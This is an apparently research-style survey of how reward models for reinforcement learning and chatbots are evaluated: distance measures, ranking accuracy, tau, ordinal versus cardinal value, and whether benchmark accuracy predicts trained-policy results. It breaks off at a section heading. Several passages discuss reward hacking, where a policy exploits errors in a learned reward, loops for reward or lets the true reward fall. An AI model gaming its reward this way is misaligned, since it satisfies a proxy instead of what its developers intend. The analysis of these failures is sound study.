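Evaluators often replace the true reward with a reference reward trained on a very large set of human judgments. They then use the reference to evaluate models that cost less to train. This has a precise justification, because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality. If the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the reference, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. But nobody can check the 0.05 without the true reward. If raters like answers with dead links, as Bai and colleagues found, the reference will score those answers highly too, and regret measured against it won't reveal the same fault in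 a learned model.

Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing many reward models, trained by different techniques or on different data, and trusting the largest group that agrees. Agreement is some evidence of correctness if the models are likely to fail in different ways, but weak evidence if they all learned from the same raters.

The training method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same problem. It finds the rare situations where the true goal and its substitute call for different behavior, and then needs a reliable reward signal in exactly those situations. They acknowledge that hand-written rewards may well be wrong there.

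One partial workaround is to stop assuming a single known reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* includes a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain. Suppose the evaluator thinks a crash is worth either −50 or −100 but doesn't know which. The car that crashes one time in ten then earns either 4 or −1, and the parked car earns 0 in both cases, so the worst-case rule prefers the parked car. Evaluators can use this rule without settling the value of a crash, but they have to list the possible values, and the answer has no guarantee if the true value is one they left out, such as −5 or −5,000.

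## Measuring ranking agreement, and what an ordering leaves out

Researchers can measure ranking agreement without knowing the true reward, because they need only comparisons that people have already made. But an ordering leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, and regret depends on those differences.

### Accuracy and Kendall's tau

For chatbots, the usual measure is ranking accuracy on comparisons kept out of the training data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie between two scores as half a correct answer, so a model that gives every answer the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing.

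Research on robots and games often uses Kendall's tau instead. Tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 80% is a tau of 0.6.

Ties need a correction. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues designed to compare a reward function's ranking with a person's, uses a version called tau-b:

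$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only for the person. Suppose a person ranks safe driving above staying parked and staying parked above crashing, while a reward function scores them 10, 0 and 0. Then P is 2, Q is 0, X₀ is 1 and Y₀ is 0, so the coefficient is 2/√6, or 0.82.

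*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare five learning methods on simulated robots. When the task was to make a humanoid stand, the paper's own method scored 0.63 and the other four scored between −0.01 and 0.35. When the task was to make a cheetah run, the paper's method scored 0.60 and an older method scored 0.88. The simulator's built-in reward replaced the person in these tests.

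### Why evaluators like rankings

People find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) says researchers have avoided asking for scores because they worry about noise, raters who use the scale differently, and the mental effort of scoring. Two raters might give the same answer a 5 and a 7, yet agree that it is better than another answer.

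A ranking check is also quick enough to use while designing a reward. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small game. The practitioners picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's own score, so it was probably more reliable than a real expert's would be. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. The resulting policies landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioner had the coefficient and 20% when they didn't. The groups had only six and five people, so both figures are rough.

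Rankings also stay the same under some changes to the reward that can't affect behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the coefficient. Potential shaping is only guaranteed to leave it unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation, or the same mix of situations. Suppose one trip starts on the motorway and has a return of 8, and another starts at home and has a return of 6. Shaping with a potential of 5 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere lowers the first return to 3 and leaves the second at 6. This reverses their order without changing any decision, so a ranking test on such pairs can reject a reward that produces the right behaviour.

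### Which pairs, and which mistakes

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on the test pairs as well as the model. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same data. One kind adds a scoring component to a language model, and the other calculates the reward from the probability that the language model gives to the answer. The first kind was usually more accurate when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, but the second did as well or better on mathematics and code.

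Muslimani and colleagues recommend testing on trajectories that show clearly different behaviour. In their small game, coefficients from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with coefficients from 1,200. But 12 trajectories are unlikely to include a rare disaster unless someone adds one deliberately.

Testing every possible pair doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose a reward model orders ten trajectories perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Of the 45 pairs, it gets the nine that include the worst trajectory wrong and the other 36 right, so its accuracy is 80% and its tau is 0.6. But a system that picks the model's top-ranked trajectory has a normalised regret of 1, the maximum.

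Suppose a second model puts the best trajectory first and reverses the order of the other nine. It correctly orders only the nine pairs that include the best trajectory, for an accuracy of 20% and a tau of −0.6. But a system that picks the trajectory this model ranks first has zero regret.

If a system draws two of the ten trajectories at random and keeps the higher-scoring one, accuracy is exactly the probability that it keeps the better one: 80% with the first model and 20% with the second. If it draws five, the worst trajectory is among them half the time, and a system using the first model then always selects it. If it considers all ten, it always selects the worst trajectory with the first model and the best with the second. The more options a system searches through, the more its behaviour depends on the top of the ranking, which accounts for only a few of the pairs used to compute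 accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine how often real reward models fail in this way.

### Ordering trajectories and ordering policies

Even a perfect ranking of trajectories can lead to bad decisions, because a system chooses a policy, and a policy usually makes several trajectories possible. Suppose crashing, staying parked and driving safely have true returns of −100, 0 and 10, and a reward model gives them −1, 0 and 10. The order is identical, so the accuracy is 100% and tau is 1. Now consider a policy with a 50–50 chance of driving safely or crashing:

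$$\text{True: } 0.5\times 10+0.5\times(-100)=-45 \qquad \text{Learned: } 0.5\times 10+0.5\times(-1)=4.5$$

The reward model ranks this gamble above staying parked, although the gamble's true value is 45 points lower. Less extreme gambles can produce the same error. Driving is better than staying parked only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11 (about 9%) under the true reward, but below 10 in 11 (about 91%) under the learned reward. The model therefore wrongly ranks every policy with a crash risk between those two figures above staying parked.

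The two kinds of order can differ because the results of actions are uncertain. If each action had exactly one possible result, the system would only have to find the best trajectory from its starting state, and a correct order over trajectories would identify it.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order. This is the theorem on which the STARC distances rest. It applies to a fixed environment with finitely many situations and actions, all of the situations reachable. In such an environment,

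$$J_1(\pi)\ge J_1(\pi') \iff J_2(\pi)\ge J_2(\pi') \quad\text{for all policies } \pi,\pi'$$

holds if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns R₁ into R₂.

The STARC distances ignore these three changes because none of them alters how policies compare. By the theorem, only these changes and their combinations preserve the order. Raising the reward for a crash from −100 to −1 divides the gap between crashing and staying parked by 100 but leaves the gap between staying parked and driving safely unchanged. No combination of the three changes can do that, so some pair of policies must swap places in the order or become tied.

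Skalse and colleagues cite a related result in their work on STARC. If two rewards never rank a pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, then they order all policies identically, or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. So unless a learned reward is equivalent to the true reward or completely indifferent, it reverses the order of some policies rather than only treating some of them as ties. The theorem leaves open how much true reward is lost through those reversals, which is what regret measures.

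### Ordinal and cardinal value

An *ordinalist* could object that the gamble example assumes what it needs to prove, because nobody can observe that a crash is worth −100 rather than −1. Ordinalists hold that only the order of outcomes is meaningful, whereas the *cardinal* view is that the sizes of the differences between outcomes are meaningful too.

Ordinalism became influential in economics in the early twentieth century. Vilfredo Pareto saw that a consumer's choices between baskets of goods reveal only a ranking, and that any numbers assigned to the baskets in the same order predict the same choices. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on rankings alone. Lionel Robbins had argued two years earlier that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

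In value learning, the 2026 follow-up by Muslimani and colleagues builds the ordinalist view into training. They call a reward function "human-aligned" if it orders every labelled pair correctly, and they train on a smoothed version of tau. They prove that, with error-free labels and as the smoothing vanishes, every human-aligned reward function is an equally good solution, whether it scores a crash at −1 or −100. In three simulated tasks, their method did at least as well as standard Bradley–Terry training. But those simulators contain little randomness, so they hardly test whether ignoring the sizes of rewards matters.

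An ordinalist can still compare some gambles. If the car otherwise arrives safely, a 10% chance of crashing is better than a 20% chance, whatever numbers one assigns to the ranked trips. But the order of the three trips doesn't determine whether a 10% chance of crashing is better than staying parked. A car faces this kind of choice whenever it sets off, though with a much lower chance of crashing.

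Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer to ordinalism was that people also have preferences between gambles, and that these reveal sizes. Set safe driving at 10 and staying parked at 0, and ask someone what chance of a crash, p, would make them indifferent between driving and staying parked. If v is the value of a crash, then

$$10(1-p)+v\,p=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v=-\frac{10(1-p)}{p}$$

An answer of 1 in 11 gives a value of −100, and an answer of 10 in 11 gives −1. The choice of 10 and 0 was arbitrary, so the method determines values only up to a scale and a zero point, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Changing the scale or zero point doesn't affect any decision. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete set of comparisons between gambles over trajectories likewise determines a reward function only up to scaling, a form of shaping, and the rewards of impossible transitions.

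Muslimani and colleagues allow for this by letting people rank gambles alongside outcomes that are certain. In their driving example, where a crash is worth −50, the reward function and the person disagree only about whether driving with a 10% chance of a crash is better than staying parked. They agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67, whereas it would be 1 if the gamble were left out.

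Ordinalists have replied that numbers obtained this way describe a person's attitude to risk and not how much they dislike a crash. Two people could dislike crashes equally and give different answers because one of them is bolder. The objection matters for measuring welfare, but less for choosing a policy, which is a choice between risks.

The practical difficulties are more serious. Most people would accept only a tiny chance of a crash. If someone would accept one in a million, the value of a crash is about −10 million, and if they would accept one in 100,000, it is about −1 million. Few people can tell those two risks apart, so the method leaves the value uncertain by a factor of ten. People also violate the theorem's axioms in predictable ways, as Maurice Allais showed in 1953. And the theorem does not resolve Robbins's objection, because each person's numbers have their own scale.

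### Getting sizes out of human error

Raters of chatbot answers never compare gambles, so a reward model's estimates of how much better one answer is than another come from the Bradley–Terry account of human error. If that account is wrong, the reward model may still rank the answers correctly but have the wrong gaps between their scores.

If crashing has a value of −100, staying parked 0 and driving safely 10, the gap between crashing and staying parked is ten times the gap between staying parked and driving safely. If the smaller gap is 1 unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, the larger is 10, and the formula predicts that people choose staying parked over a safe drive 27% of the time and a crash over staying parked about once in 22,000 comparisons.

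Now suppose that raters also press the wrong button 1% of the time, whatever the options. They choose the crash about once in 100 comparisons, which the formula converts into a gap of only 4.6. The smaller gap is almost unchanged at 0.98. On the original scale, the fitted value of a crash is −47 instead of −100, and the crash risk at which driving stops being worthwhile rises from 9% to 18%. The fitted values still rank the three trips correctly. An allowance for random answers, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, corrects the distortion only if it assumes roughly the right rate of mistakes.

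Whitfill and Slocum raise the deeper objection that the formula can give two improvements almost the same size even when one matters far more. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same, so the formula treats the two improvements as almost equal. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so the frequency for that pair is unknown, and the reward model has to infer it from other pairs.

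They prove that no training method that uses only the order of answers to each prompt can always find the model its developer would prefer, because training often improves some answers at the expense of others. In their example, model A corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and model B makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins on two prompts out of three, but A is better by 99.6 points in total. They also found such trade-offs in practice when they trained a model on ordinary comparisons and tracked 100 test prompts. The training objective improved overall but ended up worse than at the start on 27% of the prompts.

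Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This is good evidence that the amounts are more than noise, but weaker evidence that they measure what matters, because the first model was trained on the same quantity it was tested on and the payments were hypothetical.

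Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than they would under a logistic curve, and take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That inference looks doubtful, because in the model people's errors on a given pair follow a logistic curve, but the sizes of improvements can vary in any way from one pair to another.

### What a comparison expresses

All of this assumes that people compare two pieces of behaviour by how much reward each one collects. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead.

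Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips collect −2, but most people would prefer the first. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while a second clip shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The clip of the speeding car collects more reward, because only the scrape has been penalized so far.

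They propose that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret(clip)}=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

V\* is the value of behaving optimally from situation s, and Q\* is the value of first taking the action shown and then behaving optimally. Each step away from the destination loses the van 1 point and adds another step to the journey, which loses 1 more, so the two steps away have a total regret of 4. The steps towards the destination have a regret of 0. The probability of choosing a clip follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with negative regret in place of reward.

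To test this, they taught people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average cross-entropy loss (lower is better) was 0.57 for a model based on people judging decisions and 0.62 for one based on people judging reward collected. Random guessing gives 0.69. With enough data, both models led to near-optimal behaviour, but with few comparisons the decision-based model did so more often. One game is limited evidence about human judgment, but the result is enough to cast doubt on the usual assumption that people judge reward collected.

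It also changes what ranking agreement means. If people judge decisions, even the *true* reward can fail to match their rankings. It ties the two van clips and puts the two car clips in the opposite order from people's. A function that agreed with people on every clip would measure the quality of each decision, called the *optimal advantage*, instead of the reward.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) proves that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leads to the same best policies as the true reward, because it amounts to the true reward with shaping added. Learned approximations are riskier. For example, if errors give a loop of actions a positive total reward, the system can gain by repeating the loop forever instead of finishing the task. The optimal advantage also depends on the environment. If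 a road closes, the best turn at a junction may change even though people still want the same thing.

Comparisons of decisions can also reveal something about how much outcomes differ in value, which comparisons of outcomes leave out. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning 11. If the win were worth 9, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the gamble would no longer be worth taking. Raters who judge decisions without error would prefer the gamble when the win is worth 11, even if they saw it lose, and the safe option when the win is worth 9, even if they saw the gamble win. Their choices therefore show whether the win is worth more or less than 10. But raters need to know the odds and recognise the best action, which is hard in tasks they couldn't do themselves.

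The delivery game involved no chance, so it couldn't separate the quality of a decision from the change in expected return (the reward collected plus any improvement in the van's prospects). Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* and test whether the wording of the question matters. Asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which they preferred, shifted their choices significantly towards reward collected. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had a smaller, non-significant effect. In a version with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to expected return instead moved people significantly towards judging decisions. These experiments, with nine or ten people per group, suggest that wording matters, but not that designers can reliably control its effect.

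For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the rival accounts largely agree because nothing happens after the answer. They differ in longer conversations. Suppose one reply asks a clarifying question, and another guesses what the user meant and is partly right by luck. A rater who judges the results so far would choose the guess, while a rater with the same values who judges the decisions might choose the question. If the raters choose differently, a reward model's ranking can match only one of theirs.

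## Whether ranking accuracy predicts how the trained policy behaves

Researchers test whether ranking accuracy predicts behaviour by measuring the accuracy of several reward models, using each one to select answers or train a policy, and comparing the results. In most of these studies, accuracy predicts how well best-of-n sampling works fairly well, but it is much less reliable for reinforcement learning.

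### Accuracy and regret in a controlled test

Because the true reward was unavailable, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models in its place in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served once as the "golden" reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs.

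For each pair, they optimised one policy for the learned reward and another for the golden reward, with identical settings, and calculated how much of the possible gain the first policy achieved:

$$\text{share of gain kept}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the expected golden reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised for the learned reward, and π\* is the policy optimised for the golden reward. If π\* raises J by 2 points over π₀ and π raises it by 1.5, then π's share of the achievable gain is 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is a form of regret, scaled by the gain that training could have achieved.

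The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. Reward models of nearly equal accuracy produced policies with quite different regret. Calibration error had almost no predictive value, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

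This setting probably overstates how well accuracy predicts the policy's behaviour. Random label flips add noise, whereas real reward models also have systematic faults, such as favouring answers with dead links. Wen and colleagues also measured accuracy on the same prompts that they later used to test the policies. As they reworded more of the prompts in the accuracy test, the correlation between accuracy and the PPO results fell steadily.

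For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test pairs set a middling answer against a poor one. For PPO, accuracy on pairs of a top answer and a middling one predicted it better. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so mistakes near the top of the ranking matter more.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Accuracy would then determine how much of a gain in the learned reward is, on average, a gain in the true reward. The share would be half at 75% accuracy and about nine-tenths at 90%, and the true reward would never fall. In the experiments, the golden reward hardly fell under strong optimisation when one model supplied it. When another model supplied it, it declined for nearly every learned reward, even at similar accuracy. Something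 other than independent noise caused this decline, and accuracy couldn't detect it.

### Selecting answers and training on them

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models of widely varying quality. An open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and each reward model picked one answer per question. The average test score of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

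This is strong evidence that accuracy helps in choosing a reward model to select among answers, though the design made a high correlation easier to get. A wide range of quality raises any correlation. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because so many of a stronger model's 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO and averaged its results over nine tests. Before training, its average was 54.1. Six of the 17 show the pattern:

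| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based reward model was the best of the 17 at selecting answers, but training on it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark was among the worst selectors and improved the policy by 6.1 points. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor training results, but across the 14 highest-scoring models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7.

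That negative figure comes mostly from a mismatch between reward model and policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 share a base model but differ in their later training, and all three Llama-based reward models did badly with PPO. Two Tulu-based reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO did somewhat better, at 57.0 and 58.5. The nine well-matched models with reasonable scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but only from 59.5 to 60.7 in the PPO results.

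Malik and colleagues did not establish why lineage matters so much. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among answers from that same starting policy, so the reason can't be only that a reward model misjudges answers from a policy of another lineage. At least part of the problem must arise during training. For example, the policy may drift towards answers that the reward model judges badly, or the scores may give it too little to learn from.

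### Why a flat reward teaches slowly

Best-of-n sampling uses only the top of the reward model's ranking, while reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores. The usual algorithms are *policy gradient* methods, which make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest case, the policy stores a number s(y) for each answer y, and a higher number means a higher probability. Training changes the number at the rate

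$$\frac{d\,s(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big[\hat r(y)-\bar r\,\big]$$

where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r̂(y) its score and r̄ the average score of the policy's answers.

Suppose the policy gives a good answer and a bad one equally often, and two reward models both rank the good one higher, so each has 100% accuracy. If the first model scores the answers 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the push towards the good answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the second scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the average is the same but the push is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, fifty times weaker.

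*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a theorem about *reward variance*, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's answers and their mean. The minimum training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. A reward model with a thousandth of the variance therefore has a minimum ten times as long, however accurate it is.

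Multiplying every score by fifty is not an easy fix, because the algorithm estimates each policy update from a small sample of answers, and larger scores also amplify the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, this rescaling made no difference to the trends. When all reward models are on a common scale, a model's usefulness depends on which answers it separates. A model that separates terrible answers from decent ones but gives all decent answers nearly the same score is useful for training a bad policy but provides little training signal for a decent one.

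The experiments started from Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used an existing reward model as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers, some from the policy itself and some from other models. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order, which gave it 100% accuracy but low variance. Training on this sixth model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the other five, which ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

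After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Combining variance and accuracy gave the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is partly an artefact, because there were only six reward models and one was included to show that accuracy can mislead. The less accurate models also lost their advantage over longer training, as their true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall because of reward hacking, which accurate models are usually better at preventing.

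High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several starting policies, one reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. It was inaccurate, so those gains didn't carry over to the true reward. The best reward model depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of the four could have been right for every policy.

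### Errors that stall training, and errors that help it

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), by some of the same researchers, examines which mistakes matter. It shows that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer even when the reward is exactly right.

Suppose a prompt has 71 possible answers. The best has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%. The other 69 are bad, with a reward of −1 and a probability of 1% each. The average reward is −0.44, so the formula gives

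$$\text{best: } 0.01\times 1.44=0.014 \qquad \text{mediocre: } 0.30\times 1.24=0.37$$

The push towards the mediocre answer is about 26 times as strong as the push towards the best one, because the policy gives the mediocre answer more often. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the mediocre answer's rapid rise at first makes the best answer less likely. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. Learning then nearly stops, because the mediocre answer's reward is no longer above average and the best answer is too rare to have much effect.

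If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best answer is then the only one above average, so training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their simulations with the same three reward levels showed the same stalling, and it lasted longer when the best answer was rarer.

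They sort errors by their effect on training:

- **Harmful** errors include a high score for a bad answer, which leads to reward hacking. A middling score for a bad answer can also do harm if the answer is likelier than the best one, because the policy can stall there.
- **Benign** errors are wrong scores that stay below the policy's starting average, or that belong to answers the policy hardly ever gives.
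- **Beneficial** errors are low scores for mediocre answers that are likelier than the best one.

The claim that errors on rare answers are benign needs care when safety is at stake. The proof covers a fixed length of training, and the maximum probability it allows for those answers shrinks exponentially as that length grows. It gives no assurance about long training runs that optimize strongly for high scores, and that kind of optimization is what made the single wrong spot in Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward harmful.

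The theory also assumes one prompt, a simple policy and exact calculations instead of samples. The theorem on stalling adds the assumption that learning one answer has no direct effect on the scores of the others. Real answers overlap, and if the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it need not stall progress toward the best one.

An experiment with a real language model suggests that stalling does happen. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. Partial credit worked better in other cases, especially when the model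 almost never met both requirements at the start, because the all-or-nothing reward then gave it almost nothing to learn from.

### Counting errors by the harm they do

Ordinary accuracy gives all these errors the same weight. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which overlooks a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. For a single pair, the reward model passes if

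$$\hat r(\text{worse})<\max\{\hat r(\text{better}),\ \bar r\,\}$$

Suppose the policy's average score is 3, and the reward model gives 1 to the better answer and 2 to the worse one. This counts as a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training will generally make neither answer more likely. But the better answer may be one that the policy ought to learn, in which case harm-aware accuracy misses an error that matters. Identifying such cases requires the true reward.

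To test harm-aware accuracy, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters three times with each of 13 public reward models, for 156 training runs. Another reward model served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less true reward than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to pairs of answers that the policy was likely to produce did not reliably help.

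But none of the versions achieved a rank correlation above 0.4, and in some settings the correlation was negative. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 for PPO. The gap is probably because their ten reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, whereas these 13 came from different developers and differed in many ways. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Shang and colleagues also suspect that there is a limit to how well any measure based only on rankings can predict the results, because rankings contain so little information about the true reward.

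### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which answer a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two good answers, only one of which meets that user's criteria. The best reward model tested was right on no more than 76% of pairs in any of the three subject areas.

Six reward models were used to select among 16 answers from a very small language model (best-of-n) and to train it with PPO. A larger language model then judged the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. For the two parts of an older personalised benchmark, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

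With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these figures differs reliably from zero. The least accurate model, which got 54% of pairs right on average, came second in both uses. Two of the six models left the policy worse on average than it had been before PPO.

The paper's other measures look much better. One of them, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), was 0.92 for best-of-n and 0.93 for PPO. But NDCG depends mostly on the top of the list. With six models, they are worth 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points, from the best in practice to the worst, and a model's points are discounted more the lower the benchmark ranks it. Because the benchmark correctly put the best model first, NDCG could not have fallen below 0.90, even if the other five were in exactly the wrong order. A completely reversed list would still score 0.50.

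Another measure, rank-biased overlap, was 0.57 for the new benchmark and 0.37 for the older ones. The difference of 0.20 equals the measure's weight for first place. Such measures suit a developer who only wants to find the best reward model. But the high scores come mainly from one correct pick, which a random guess would get right one time in six. Ma and colleagues therefore have some evidence that their benchmark finds the best model, but very little that it ranks the rest correctly.

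### Where accuracy is still useful

One argument for accuracy is that it is quick to measure. Running RewardBench 2 on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes, while Shang and colleagues needed 156 training runs to find out which reward models worked best. Accuracy also has a theoretical justification for best-of-n sampling, since a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer available, however close together its scores are.

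This defence is largely right for selection, but weaker when an imperfect reward model chooses among very many answers, as with the ten trajectories. The correlation of 0.87 was measured with 16 answers and doesn't show what would happen with thousands.

For reinforcement learning, developers can use accuracy to rule out reward models that would ruin a policy, but not to choose reliably among the decent ones. Accuracy depends on the reward model and the test pairs, whereas the result of training also depends on which answers the policy already gives, how far the algorithm moves it and for how long. For this purpose, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of the top-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy and prompts, rather than downloading the model itself.

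Developers can also sample some of the policy's answers and check how much the reward model's scores for them vary, which takes far less compute than a training run. It is less clear whether they should also measure accuracy on those answers. In the Pythia experiments, reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the policy's own answers, though using five answers per prompt instead of two helped slightly.

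These results provide little evidence about rare disasters, because every study measured average performance on fairly ordinary prompts. The policies also had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

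## Measuring whether a reward model's uncertainty is calibrated

Ranking accuracy is an average over a set of comparisons. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly may be nearly always right about some kinds of pairs and little better than chance on others. Its probabilities should distinguish these cases, and calibration is the usual test of whether those probabilities match how often the model is right.

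### Calculating the calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. Evaluators often use ten groups of equal width, and larger groups count for more:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{stated}_m-\text{observed}_m\big|$$

Here n is the number of comparisons and n_m is the number in group m. Suppose a reward model has scored the answers in 1,000 comparisons. The stated probability for each comparison is the probability the model assigns to the answer it scores higher.

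| Comparisons | Average stated probability | How often people chose that answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 58% | 0.02 |
| 300 | 75% | 70% | 0.05 |
| 200 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.055. The gap in the last group is much larger than this average: the stated probabilities imply one mistake in twenty, and the model makes one in five. Some researchers therefore also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which is 0.15 here.

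Preference datasets usually list the preferred answer first. An evaluator who then checks how often the first answer won will find that it always did, whatever probability the model gave it. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) avoid this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by entering every comparison twice, once in each order, so that the first answer wins in exactly half of the entries. Using the probability of the higher-scoring answer, as in the table, gives the same ECE.

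"Calibrated" has a second meaning in this field. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated reward" for the share of the original model's answers that a given answer outscores. This is a kind of rank, and it does not measure whether probabilities match frequencies.

### Perfectly calibrated and useless

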